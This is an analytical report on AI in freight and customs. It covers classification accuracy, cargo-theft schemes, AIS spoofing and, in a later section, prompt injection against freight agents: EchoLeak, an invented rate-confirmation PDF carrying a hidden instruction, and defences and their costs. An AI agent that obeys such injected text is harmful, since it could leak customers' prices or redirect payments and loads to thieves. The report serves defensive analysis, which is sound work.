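The software vendor Harmonize claims much better results in *How We Achieved 96.5% HTS Classification Accuracy with AI*. The 96.5% is for ten-digit codes on 200 ATLAS products. Harmonize's software searches the same public rulings database that the ATLAS products came from, so it could look up the answers unless the company removed the rulings behind the test products. A customer could run a fairer test with products that its own brokers have classified and that have no published ruling.

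### Automation and the licensed broker

One reason to automate customs classification is the volume of declarations, which exceeds a billion a year according to World Customs Organization figures cited by Zhang and colleagues. Thomson Reuters, which sells trade software, says that in June 2026 CBP suspended the exemption for shipments worth up to $800, so every shipment to the United States now needs a ten-digit code. Yuvraj and Devarakonda estimate that their model can classify 1,000 products for about 70 cents in computing costs.

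People also classify inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues found that countries classify even a common video cable differently. A single model could at least classify similar products alike, but only while the company keeps using it. When the researchers ran their procedure with two versions of Qwen3.6, the two gave different six-digit codes for 143 of the 632 products (23%).

The case for a broker rests on the consequences of an error. Thomson Reuters' *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance* acknowledges that a tool that is right 90% of the time saves work in most business tasks. But a wrong customs code can bring penalties, delays and sometimes personal liability.

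American rules also reserve part of the work for licensed brokers. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, describes a January ruling on a foreign company without a broker's licence. CBP allows such a company's software to suggest six-digit codes, but requires a licence for suggesting eight- or ten-digit codes that importers may use in official filings. Finn, a trade lawyer, thinks general guidance with a meaningful disclaimer may still be allowed. Green Worldwide Shipping's *CBP Defines Limits of Unlicensed Digital Platforms in Ruling HQ H350722* takes the stricter view that a disclaimer makes no difference when an importer may use the ten-digit code in a filing. The ruling also covers software that extracts filing data from shipping documents. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, the law counts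 preparing even part of a customs document as customs business.

When GPT-5 used search tools, 38% of its codes were already wrong at six digits and 53% were wrong at ten. About seven in ten of the wrong codes therefore had an error before the national digits, so a broker who accepted the first six digits and filled in the rest would miss most of the errors.

Freight companies have published little about when their staff step in. C.H. Robinson says that brokers validate the documents its agents prepare, but not what would make a broker reject a code. Zhang and colleagues give more detail about their system. If the product description doesn't settle the national digits, the system stops at six digits and flags the ambiguity. It also offers three candidate codes, with arguments for and against each. The benchmark's six-digit code was among the three for 78.3% of products, so a reviewer who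 assumed that one of them must be right could be wrong in about one case in five.

A company could send a product to a broker whenever its title conflicts with its material field, two models give it different six-digit codes, or its code is missing from the current tariff. The gloves would have failed the first and third tests. None of the three relies on the model's confidence in its own answer.

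### Dangerous goods

A wrong tariff code usually causes a financial loss or a delay, but a missing dangerous goods declaration can lead to a fire. The shipper uses this separate document to identify the hazard, for instance with the number UN 3480 for lithium-ion batteries. The carrier needs the declaration to decide whether to accept the goods and where to stow them, and the crew need it to know what is burning if a fire starts.

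Suppose a seller describes a carton of power banks as "phone accessories". A model that prepares the shipping papers from this description might choose the code for plastic phone cases and leave out the battery declaration. Ordinary software could stop any shipment that has the code for lithium-ion batteries (8507.60) but no declaration. It would miss this one, because the same vague description produced both errors. A shipper could also write such a description on purpose to avoid the restrictions on batteries.

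HSCodeComp and ATLAS don't test whether models recognise dangerous goods. A model that fails to recognise them could plausibly cause a fire, but there is no documented case of this. To identify power banks, the forwarder would have to ask the seller whether the product contains a battery, whatever code the model chose.

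## Cargo theft and false shipment data

Shippers can lie about their goods, for example by hiding batteries behind a vague description. Cargo thieves more often lie about who they are, and some use a real trucking company's name, email account and federal registration. A language model can therefore book the wrong carrier even if it understands the thief's message correctly.

### How thieves take over a carrier

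The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), a public warning from April, describes how thieves have broken into the computers of brokers and carriers since at least 2024. The scheme often begins with an email that appears to come from a broker, perhaps about a contract or a poor service rating. A link in the email leads an employee to install software that gives the thieves control of the company's computers. The thieves also post fake loads on load boards, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and trick the carriers that bid.

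The thieves pose as a carrier whose accounts they control and bid on real loads. To keep up the impersonation, they change the carrier's contact details at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency that registers American trucking companies. They also update its insurance information so that it can take freight it previously refused. Once they win a load, they pass it to a driver who may know little of the plot and give him altered papers with a new destination, where the goods are moved to an accomplice's truck. The real carrier may learn of the theft only when brokers call about missing loads. The thieves sometimes demand a ransom from the broker for the load's location.

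In double brokering, a carrier that has accepted a load reassigns it to another carrier. The British hauliers' association, RHA, takes a neutral view of the practice in *AI-powered freight scams and 'Double Brokering' networks target haulage industry*, which says that it works well between trusted parties. In the United States, however, a federal statute quoted on the website of the freight company England Logistics forbids a carrier to broker loads unless it has also registered as a broker.

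Double brokering can be fraud even when the goods arrive. *Testimony of Lewie Pugh* (Pugh, 2025), given to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of an association of small trucking businesses, describes how this works. A criminal poses as a carrier to get a load from a broker, then poses as a broker to hire a trucker. The trucker delivers the goods, the real broker pays the criminal, and the trucker gets nothing. If the broker is paying $2,000, the criminal can promise the trucker $2,400, because he never intends to pay it.

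A self-described thief told FreightWaves that he used to double-broker loads for the money but started stealing them because brokers were trying to catch him.

### What the thefts cost

The FBI puts cargo theft losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, 60% more than in 2024, with an average of $273,990 a theft. Verisk, a data company whose CargoNet service collects reports of cargo theft, had published the same figures three months earlier in *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026). The total equals the 2,646 confirmed thefts Verisk counted multiplied by the average value. Confirmed thefts rose by 18% and the average value by about a third, which together account for the 60% increase.

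The FBI's $725 million figure covers cargo theft of every kind, including loaded trailers taken from parking lots, although it appears in a warning about computer-enabled schemes. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) breaks down 677 incidents from April to June 2026 by type, classifying 378 as theft and 158 as fictitious pickups, in which someone collects a load under false pretences. Incidents were down 26% on a year earlier, but losses more than doubled because of several multimillion-dollar thefts.

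These totals are also provisional. In July, Verisk estimated losses for the first half of 2026 at more than $359 million. In August, it estimated second-quarter losses at $304.6 million. Adding its earlier first-quarter figure of $131.6 million brings the first-half total to about $436 million.

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2025), the trucking industry's research body, gives a much larger figure, an upper limit of $6.6 billion a year. Chris Spear of the American Trucking Associations gave the full range, $1.83 billion to $6.56 billion, in testimony to Congress. ATRI's theft data cover 2023, when CargoNet's total was $332 million according to Heavy Duty Trucking, about one-twentieth of ATRI's upper limit.

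CargoNet adds up the value of goods in the thefts it hears about, while ATRI surveyed companies and estimated the cost to the whole industry, including indirect costs such as downtime and searching for a missing truck. CCJ's *Cargo theft costs trucking $18 million per day, most loads never recovered* reports that the survey found 555 thefts from motor carriers, with goods worth $16.2 million, and that ATRI put the indirect costs at three to six times the value of the goods. Most of ATRI's multibillion-dollar estimate therefore comes from scaling up a sample and applying a multiplier. The average loss per theft in the survey was $29,108, a quarter of CargoNet's average for that year, which suggests that ATRI captured many small thefts that CargoNet never hears about.

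ThaiCERT's *Cyberattacks Fuel Cargo Theft in the Logistics Industry, Causing Billions in Losses* (2026) presents $6.6 billion as North American losses from cyber-enabled theft in 2025, but ATRI's figure covers all cargo theft and uses data from 2023. *Grand Theft Cargo* (Lacey, 2026) repeats an insurance crime bureau's higher estimate of $15 billion to $35 billion without explaining how the bureau reached it.

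Highway, a company that sells fraud prevention, says it blocked 1,986,995 fraudulent emails in 2025, up 117%, and more than 8.5 million fraudulent phone numbers, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Freight Fraud Index Reveals Rise of Carrier-Involved Theft*. That is about 750 blocked emails for each theft that CargoNet confirmed. Highway's count can double without any change in crime, because it depends on what its software treats as fraudulent and how many customers the company has.

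### Criminals' use of AI

The FBI's description of the scheme doesn't mention AI, and none of the steps requires it. People in the trade disagree about how much criminals already use it. In February 2026, marine insurers and a cargo security association said that the use of AI was not yet established but would accelerate theft by making it easier to forge documents, hide identities and steal passwords. Their position appears in The Maritime Executive's *AI Contributes to Surge in Cargo Theft and Freight Fraud* (2026), though the headline overstates it.

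David Mitsui of Total Quality Logistics, one of the largest American freight brokers, says in Transport Topics' *Trucking Firms Face AI-Enabled Fraud Schemes* that his company is seeing more falsified shipping documents, altered insurance certificates, manipulated driver's licences and edited photographs of cargo. Keith Lewis, who runs operations at CargoNet, says in Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* that he constantly sees thieves send AI-made pictures of a truck broken down or stopped by police to explain a delay.

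Neither man gives a count, and forgers can edit certificates with ordinary image software, so the two men's accounts are good evidence that forgery has increased but weaker evidence that AI use has. The defence is much the same whether or not the forger used AI. Emily Williams of Geotab, which sells fleet-tracking systems, suggests comparing a driver's story about a breakdown with the engine's fault codes. This works even against a flawless fake picture, because the codes come from the truck, not the driver.

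### When an agent takes the booking

No reported theft so far involves a deceived AI agent. This is only mildly reassuring because companies often keep thefts quiet to protect their reputations and insurance premiums, and the published statistics don't separate bookings made by software from those made by people. The claims about agents below are inferred from thefts in which people were deceived.

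Agents should do well at checks that mostly require patience. Truck News describes a broker that lost nearly a dozen loads of copper and electronics, worth almost $5 million by Lewis's estimate, to a carrier whose profile listed only six trucks. A busy employee may not think to ask, as Lewis does, how six trucks could pick up 10 or 11 loads, but ordinary software can compare a carrier's open bookings with its fleet size every time. The vendor WireBee offers similar consistency in screening brokers' incoming calls. FreightWaves' *Securing the voice layer* describes its AI system, which WireBee says stops fraudulent callers before an employee picks up.

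A language model agent that books loads faster also helps thieves. According to FreightWaves' *Catch Me If You Can*, a believable identity, a working email address and phone number, access to load boards and a willing broker can be enough to steal a load within hours. If a broker takes an hour to confirm a booking, a colleague has time to notice a problem, such as a Texas load booked by a carrier that never goes there. An agent that confirms in two minutes removes that chance unless the company builds in a pause.

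Choosing carriers by price can increase the risk of theft. Truck News reports that thieves posing as carriers offer low rates for valuable loads. If nine honest carriers ask between $2,000 and $2,400 for a load, and a thief posing as a qualified carrier asks $1,900, an agent told to book the cheapest qualified carrier will choose the thief. Similarly, choosing the cheapest route plan favours a plan that has dropped a constraint.

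An agent can also help a thief by disclosing shipment details, without booking anything. The Trucker's *Organized crime drives surge in high-value cargo theft* describes groups that talked employees into revealing which carrier had a shipment and whom to contact there. The thieves used this information to pose as company representatives and send the driver to a false address, without having to win the load themselves. An agent that answers questions about shipments would be a convenient source of such details, so a reviewer should examine what it discloses as well as what it can change.

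False alarms limit the usefulness of automated screening. PCS Software sells a tool that gives suspicious documents a confidence score, which one of its directors described to Transport Topics as a signal, not a guarantee. Suppose a screening tool catches 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 2% of honest carriers. If 10 of 100,000 bids come from impostors, the tool flags nine of them along with about 2,000 honest bids. Only about one in 223 flagged bids comes from an impostor, and employees who have cleared 200 honest carriers in a row may stop looking closely.

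Calling to confirm the carrier takes longer than computing a score, but it is cheap enough that cost is a poor reason to skip it for valuable freight. If a call takes $10 of an employee's time, calling pays for itself by preventing one average theft in about 27,000 calls. The break-even point varies with the load, since thieves prefer goods such as copper and computer parts, and with who is legally liable for the loss.

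### When the register is wrong

The call only helps if the number really belongs to the carrier. CCJ's *Combatting freight fraud in the spot market* gives the standard advice to call the number in FMCSA's records, not one received by text message. This defeats a thief who has copied a carrier's name and supplied his own phone number. Pugh told the Senate that such copying is easy because FMCSA's website shows every carrier's registration number, address and telephone number, and that its safety records help thieves choose a carrier that brokers will trust.

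The advice fails against the scheme in the FBI's warning because the thief has changed the number in the register. A compliance service that draws on the register will then supply the false number too. An agent could compare the carrier's email, the compliance service and the register, find that they agree, and book the load with great confidence, even though all three numbers came from the thief.

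In Transport Topics, Ben Barnes of McLeod Software advises, "Call the number you know." He means a number from the broker's earlier dealings with the carrier, which a thief cannot alter by changing the federal record. But the broker has to protect its own copy. If an agent may update a carrier's phone number in response to an email, the thief can replace the known number before the broker calls.

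A broker has no phone number on file for a carrier it has never used. It could keep dated copies of the register to check for recent changes. If a carrier's contact or insurance details have changed in, say, the past 30 days, the broker would hold any booking from that carrier until an employee reaches someone at the old number. Honest carriers that have just moved offices would wait longer for their first load.

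The federal government has tried to make the register more reliable. Before May 2026, applicants for a registration number needed only an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). The new system, Motus, requires a government identity document and a scan of the applicant's face. FMCSA (2026) said in April that Motus would also check about 800,000 existing registrants when they first used it, and that a contractor would verify the businesses.

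These checks should stop many invented carriers and make it harder to take over an account with a stolen password. The agency describes them as part of registration and first access, so it is unclear whether a thief who breaks into an account later would face another scan. The department claimed that Motus will stop fraud "dead in its tracks" on launch day, before there were any results.

Criminals can also buy a genuine registration. Pugh says they offer truckers between $2,000 and $40,000 for their operating authority, depending on the company's age and safety record, and then exploit its reputation. Truck News' *CargoNet observes thefts declining in Q1, but it's not the full story* reports Verisk's explanation that existing anti-fraud tools work well enough to force thieves into new methods, such as buying carriers. By the second quarter of 2026, Verisk was recording fewer thefts through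 recently bought carriers, while email break-ins and misdirected shipments continued at a steady rate.

### False positions on land and at sea

After a truck leaves, the broker follows it through tracking data, which thieves can also falsify. Truck News mentions fake satellite signals that make a shipment's tracker report the wrong location, and the RHA warns of invented tracking records that show a diverted load reaching its proper address. An agent that reads "delivered" may close the file and clear the invoice. Checking with the receiver would reveal that the load never arrived.

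Ships can also report false data, though usually no theft is involved. Large commercial ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The position normally comes from the ship's satellite receiver. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal and spoofing replaces it with a false one, so the ship may unintentionally broadcast a wrong position. Someone on board can also deliberately enter or transmit false data.

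Two accidents in 2025 drew attention to the danger of satellite interference, though neither is evidence about language models. In May, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and the maritime analytics company Windward linked the grounding to satellite interference. In June, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during widespread interference in the area. Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships, so the presence of interference does not prove that it caused a particular accident.

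False AIS data would more plausibly lead an agent ashore to cause a commercial loss than a collision. Suppose AIS shows a container ship waiting outside the port when it is 200 nautical miles away. At 16 knots, the ship will arrive twelve and a half hours later than the agent expects, and the trucks the agent booked will wait at the terminal. If the agent also advises on routes, it might send a ship around congestion that doesn't exist.

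Ordinary software can catch crude errors in a ship's reported position. If a container ship's reported position moves 60 nautical miles in an hour, the ship would have had to travel at 60 knots, which no container ship can do. A false position that drifts from the true one by half a mile an hour passes the same test and is six miles off after twelve hours. Checking a second tracking website may not help, because both sites may display the same AIS broadcast, just as a compliance service may repeat the altered register. Officers on the bridge can compare the satellite position with radar, depth soundings and landmarks, and the planner ashore can ask the terminal whether the ship has arrived.

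### Confirmation through another channel

Verisk identifies business email compromise as the main entry point for many of the most sophisticated thefts in the second quarter of 2026. In these cases the thief writes from the victim's real account and can look up the right names, shipment numbers and contacts. Careful reading can catch a misspelled domain or a clumsy certificate, but these emails contain no such signs of fraud, whether or not they include a hidden instruction to the model.

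Probability theory makes the limit precise. A piece of evidence changes the odds of fraud as follows:

```
odds of fraud after = odds of fraud before × P(evidence | fraud) / P(evidence | genuine)
```

If a thief can send exactly the email that an honest customer would send, the email is as probable from a thief as from an honest customer. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the email doesn't change the odds that the sender is a thief, and even a better model can't distinguish the two from the email alone.

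Suppose a broker receives 1,000 requests to change a delivery address, of which 40 are fraudulent. If the forgeries are perfect, even a perfect reader can't tell them from genuine requests, so the risk for each request is still 4%. The broker then calls the customer at a number it already has on file. Customers confirm 95% of the 960 genuine requests, or 912. Thieves have redirected the phone in 5% of the fraudulent cases, so they confirm two. Among the confirmed requests, the risk is now 2 in 914, or about 0.2%. The call lowers the risk only to the extent that thieves can't answer it. If they controlled every phone line and confirmed as often as honest customers do, they would confirm 38 requests, and the risk would be 38 in 950, or 4% again.

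A reviewer can therefore identify what the thief might control and look for a source of information outside that control. The checks in the last column are inferences from the cases above.

| What the thief controls | A check that fails | A check that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| A look-alike email address | Replying to the email | Calling the number in the federal register |
| The carrier's real email account | Writing to the carrier's usual address | Calling a number from earlier dealings |
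| The carrier's entry in the register | Calling the number listed there | Calling a number stored before the entry changed |
| The carrier's telephone line | Any call to the carrier | Comparing the driver, truck and plates at the dock with details from earlier loads |
| The carrier itself, after buying it | All checks of the registration | Looking for a recent change of owner, or more loads than trucks |
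| The driver's instructions after pickup | Everything done before pickup | Having the driver confirm a new address with the broker, and the broker with the customer |

The last row matters more as brokers get better at choosing carriers. Highway reports that late in 2025 thieves began letting honest carriers collect loads and then sending false requests to reroute them. Verisk warns that a change of address after pickup bypasses controls that cover only carrier selection. A company whose agent handles such requests could have ordinary software lock the delivery address at pickup and unlock it only after an employee has called the customer at the phone number on file.

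## Instructions hidden in messages and documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text that works as an instruction into an email, a PDF or a web page, and a language model reads it while doing another task. The attack targets only the model, whereas a thief's false email asking a broker to reroute a load can fool an employee as easily as a model. There is no documented case of prompt injection in freight. The best-known case involves an office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and most of the evidence on defences comes from laboratory tests.

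### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. If a clerk types a sentence into the field for a carrier's name, the transportation management system stores it as a name, because its programmers decided in advance what happens to that field. A language model receives commands and data together as one stretch of text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software developers, explains that the surrounding program builds a long document and the model works out how it should continue. In a broker's office, this document might start with the developer's standing instructions, followed by an employee's request, a carrier's email and the results of database searches.

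*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each time an agent uses a tool, the result is added to the same text as the developer's instructions, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it. Developers label the parts that come from outside, for example with a note that an email is "for information only". Such labels may help, but they are text too, and nothing forces the model to follow them. An outsider's wording can still draw the model's attention (the internal weighting of each part of the text) away from the developer's instructions.

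An injected instruction can cause wider damage than a false fact. Suppose a carrier's document gives a price of $2,400 when the parties agreed on $2,100. A model that copies the wrong price is still doing the job it was given, and comparing it with the agreed price will catch the error. An injected instruction changes the job, so the model might copy the right price and then use any of its tools for something unrelated. Checking the document's facts won't reveal this, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

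Telling the model to ignore all instructions in documents isn't practical, since many freight documents exist to give instructions. A customer's shipping guide might include an instruction to deliver to Dayton whenever the Columbus dock is closed. The agent should follow that instruction and ignore one that an outsider has added, even though both arrive the same way.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot disclose this data by sending a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text leads a model to use data the outsider has no right to see. "Zero-click" means the employee doesn't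 have to click anything for the attack to work.

exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's advisory, which rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity but says only that an attacker could "disclose information over a network". The discoverers were more specific. They said an attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning whatever the program had gathered for the model to read, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. That data could come from any of the user's connected Microsoft 365 services, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. These include Outlook, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams.

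Copilot can open only what the employee using it is allowed to open, but heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that this can include sensitive material. At a freight broker, a dispatcher's account might hold customers' prices and carriers' bank letters.

Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, so there is no evidence that any customer lost data. The press reports repeat Microsoft's statement without independently confirming it. In SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, however, Deb Banerjee of the security vendor Anvilogic writes that the attack "exfiltrated confidential files to an attacker-controlled server". Given Microsoft's statement, this probably describes what the researchers demonstrated, not a theft from a customer.

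Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It didn't explain in its advisory what it had changed. Willison (2025) writes in a blog post that Aim Labs reported the flaw in January and that the fix was in place by 11 June. Customers therefore used a vulnerable product for some part of those five months without knowing it, and they can't easily test the fix.

Copilot continued to have this kind of problem after the repair. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another command injection flaw that could disclose information, and its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* belongs to the same broad category. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated both.

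Willison blames such leaks on the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. Freight agents can also cause losses without leaking anything, because changing a delivery address requires no secret data.

### A rate confirmation with an added instruction

A rate confirmation records the price and terms that a broker and a carrier have agreed for one load. In an invented example, a broker agrees to pay a carrier $2,100 to take a load of pumps from the port of Norfolk to Columbus, and charges the customer $2,600. The carrier emails back a signed PDF, which the broker's AI agent reads to complete the booking. The PDF also contains an instruction to the agent, added by the carrier or by a thief who controls the carrier's mailbox.

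An employee who opened the PDF might see nothing wrong. In 27 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the attackers disguised or hid their instructions, for example by burying them in long documents or images.

The worst outcome depends on what the agent can do. The table assumes the broker gives this carrier 200 loads a year at $2,100 each and owes it for 40 of them.

| What the agent can do | Worst outcome | Can the broker undo it? |
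|---|---|---|
| Fill in a form with the load number, carrier, price and pickup date | A missed pickup, or a wrong price such as $2,400, which costs $300 | Yes, if someone compares the form with the booking in time |
| Also read customers' prices and reply to the carrier | The carrier learns of the $2,600 and asks for $2,500 from then on, which costs 200 × $400 = $80,000 a year | No, because the carrier now knows the price |
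| Also change payment details | The broker pays 40 × $2,100 = $84,000 into a thief's account | Rarely, once the money has moved on |
| Also change a delivery address | The whole load disappears; the FBI's average for a cargo theft in 2025 was $273,990 | Rarely, once the truck has unloaded |

The PDF and the model are the same in every row. Even the last row may understate the loss, because the instruction could involve loads other than the pumps, and an agent that can edit every load in the system could redirect several at once.

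Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and Banerjee warns that false information in those notes can distort decisions weeks later. For example, an instruction saved in the agent's notes on a carrier could affect loads the broker hasn't yet booked.

### Defences and what they cost

**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access its task requires. To process the rate confirmation, it needs to read one booking and mark it as confirmed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends using short-lived credentials tied to a single task and having the affected system separately check whether the agent may take each action. An agent with such credentials could not open another customer's prices, whatever instructions the PDF contained. Someone has to define and maintain the permissions for every task, though. The agent also couldn't tell a dispatcher what the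 company paid on the same route last month, and the company may have bought it partly to answer such questions.

**Separating the reader from the actor** keeps the outsider's text away from the part of the system that can change records. It works best with a fixed output format. For the rate confirmation, the process could run as follows:

1. A program passes the PDF to a language model that has no tools and can't see any other records.
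2. The model returns four values: the load number, the carrier's registration number, the price and the pickup date.
3. The program rejects any value of the wrong type, such as words in the price field, and discards anything else the model has written.
4. The program compares the four values with the booking. If they match, it marks the load as confirmed. If they don't, it sends the document to an employee.

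The instruction in the PDF can still make the model return a wrong price, but step 4 will catch the error. The instruction can't redirect the load, because the program has no function for that. Adding a free-text "notes" field could make such an attack possible again if another agent read the notes, since they might contain the outsider's words.

But without such a field, the system loses useful information. If the carrier writes that its driver can't arrive before three o'clock, none of the four values can record this. Either an employee reads every document, which removes much of the saving, or the driver arrives at a dock where staff expected him in the morning.

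**Hard limits** restrict the size or number of an agent's actions. In Transport Topics' *AI Adoption Raises Stakes for Data Security*, Jonah McIntire, a chief product and technology officer at the trucking software company Trimble, describes how someone could ask an agent to find every percentage in a company's data and raise it by five points. Software that limited the agent to changing three records per task would prevent most of these changes, but it would also delay a genuine fuel surcharge update that applied to every customer.

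An action can be within an agent's limits on amounts without being part of its task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to expire and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a new contract.

**Human approval** can stop such an action, but it takes time. If a broker receives 1,000 rate confirmations a day and an employee spends three minutes on each, approving them all takes 50 hours of work a day. If only ten change payment details or a delivery address, approving only those takes half an hour. The employee should see the old and new values side by side, because the PDF may look normal and the agent's explanation may repeat what the attacker wants her to believe. She must then confirm the change with the carrier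 or customer through an independent channel, as with any suspected impersonation.

Approving outgoing messages also comes too late for some harms. OpenAI points out that the agent may already have read sensitive data, which could still leave by another permitted route. *Agentic AI and Security* warns that even loading an image from a website can carry data out. An agent that reads customers' prices therefore needs limits on its internet access as well as its mailbox.

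**Filtering** uses software, sometimes another language model, to look for instructions in incoming text before the agent reads it. A simple filter is quick and cheap to run, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 95% of attacks and an attacker makes 50 independent, differently worded attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This is a rough estimate, since real attempts aren't fully independent. Still, a 95% catch rate is poor protection for an agent that can redirect freight, even though it would be excellent for ordinary spam.

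### Measured protection and lost usefulness

Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences published up to October 2025, then tested eight defences. They measured how often attacks succeeded, how well the agent still did its work, and how much time and computing it used. No defence combined strong protection, full usefulness and speed.

Defences that filter or rewrite text were efficient but did not reliably stop sophisticated attacks. Those that monitor or restrict the agent's actions could enforce strict boundaries, but some raised the computing cost to as much as three times the baseline, and others refused tasks so early that the agent became unusable for complex work. Tripling the computing cost of reading a rate confirmation may be affordable if the alternative is three minutes of a clerk's time. If the delay also triples, that would be a much bigger problem for an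 agent that talks to drivers by telephone.

Earlier tests probably made many defences look more useful than they are. In those tests, the user's request usually contained everything the agent needed, so a defence could ignore outside text without harming the result. Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI benchmark around five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it finds, as when the carrier must check whether the Columbus dock is closed. Many defences that had scored well by suppressing outside text did not generalise to these tasks.

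The protection scores are doubtful too. In 14 of the 37 attack papers, researchers used automated search to find effective wording, but defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on attacks written by hand. A defence may therefore score well only because it has not been tested against strong enough attacks.

A freight company can't apply these results directly to its own agent. A system that only returns four values from a PDF is less flexible than the general-purpose agents in the tests, but the company may not need that flexibility, so the system could be both safer and more useful to it. An agent that reads shipping guides and handles exceptions does work closer to AgentPI's tasks, and its buyer should expect a harder trade-off between safety and usefulness.

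### Secure, or safe enough to use

*Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier on hidden instructions: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The guide itself is less absolute and recommends restricted access, small steps and human review, but it also tells developers not to let a language model read their email.

Freight companies can hardly follow that advice, because reading email is much of what they want an agent to do. Eric Rempel, chief innovation officer of Redwood Logistics, told Transport Topics that organisations have to open up emails, calls and voicemails for agents to work. In the same article, McIntire compared an agent that can receive emails to "a home with an unlocked door".

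OpenAI, which sells agents, argues that companies can deploy them safely if controls outside the model limit the damage. It tells companies to treat the text an agent reads as untrusted, and says instructions alone are a weak defence. It also suggests a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before another person or system has to make an independent decision. The worst the form-filling agent above could do is make a wrong entry, while an agent that can change addresses without approval could send a load to a thief.

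Schneier asks whether an outsider can take control of the agent, while OpenAI asks what the outsider could achieve by doing so, so they are partly answering different questions. A company could agree with Schneier that an outsider can take control and still use an agent whose worst possible action would cost $300. The disagreement is harder to resolve for agents with broad access, where the vendors' argument holds only if the customer sets every permission correctly and the remaining permissions are harmless in combination.

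EchoLeak gives some support to both sides. Microsoft, with far more security staff than any freight broker, sold a product that an attacker could turn against its user with a single email. But Microsoft also fixed the flaw for every customer at once, apparently before criminals had used it.

### Trimble's case for a single agent

Trimble argues that companies can reduce the risk by using fewer agents. In *One agent, zero compromise*, McIntire (2026) describes a company that keeps adding agents until nobody can explain how the whole system works. When a shipment goes to the wrong place, staff have to trace the decision through handovers between agents. He recommends one agent with documented limits, a log of every action and access only to the data it needs.

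Two of his colleagues make the same argument in the trade press, in FleetOwner's *Making the case for consolidating to one secure AI agent* and in *Fragmented AI* (Vanden Wyngaert and Pires, 2026). Trimble has a commercial interest in the argument because it launched such a product, Arc Agent, in August (Trimble, 2026). Its main statistic is a Gartner prediction that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Even if that proves correct, it doesn't show that one agent is more secure than several.

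Agents that trust one another's messages can pass on an attack, and Logistics Viewpoints' *Secure by Design* (2026) warns that one malicious input can steer a whole group of agents. Because the result looks like a consensus, employees may be less likely to question it. At C.H. Robinson, where a planner coordinates many agents, a reviewer would want to know whether each agent checks what it receives from the others.

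Combining several agents into one can combine their access. Suppose a broker has four agents. One turns customers' emails into orders, another confirms bookings from carriers' documents, a third pays invoices and a fourth answers support questions. If the four are isolated, an outsider's text can influence only the action of the agent that reads it, so there are four routes from an input to an action. If one agent does all four jobs with a single set of permissions, text from any source can influence any action. That makes 16 routes (4 × 4), including one by which a hostile support question could lead to a payment.

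However, the number of routes depends on what each agent can read and do, as well as on the number of agents. Four agents that pass messages freely can also create 16 routes, with a worse record of what happened. A single agent has four routes if it receives only the permissions for its current task and retains nothing it read during earlier tasks.

Trimble's descriptions differ on how much an agent should do. McIntire recommends one "scoped tightly" to a few costly workflows, but the FleetOwner article calls for one that integrates with "all business aspects", which would at some point need access to almost everything. Arc Agent connects to transportation management systems, Gmail and Outlook, extracts data from emails and PDFs, and can enter it directly into a company's official records. Customers can also create new skills for it by describing them in ordinary language, without an engineer.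 Trimble says the product has guardrails, human-in-the-loop controls and risk review workflows, but the launch announcement doesn't specify whether each skill has separate permissions.

Consolidation also affects how a company responds to an attack. Banerjee recommends automatic circuit breakers that revoke an agent's access as soon as it behaves abnormally. A company with one agent has only one set of credentials to revoke, but revoking them could stop order entry, bookings and payments together. A broker with separate agents could shut down the one that reads carriers' documents and keep paying its bills.

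Trimble's products touch an estimated 65% of long-distance trucking capacity in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *AI & Logistics*. That figure covers all its products, and Arc Agent will have far fewer users. If the agent became as common, a single flaw could expose many competing companies at once, as EchoLeak could have done to Copilot's users, though Trimble could presumably also fix the flaw for all of them at once.

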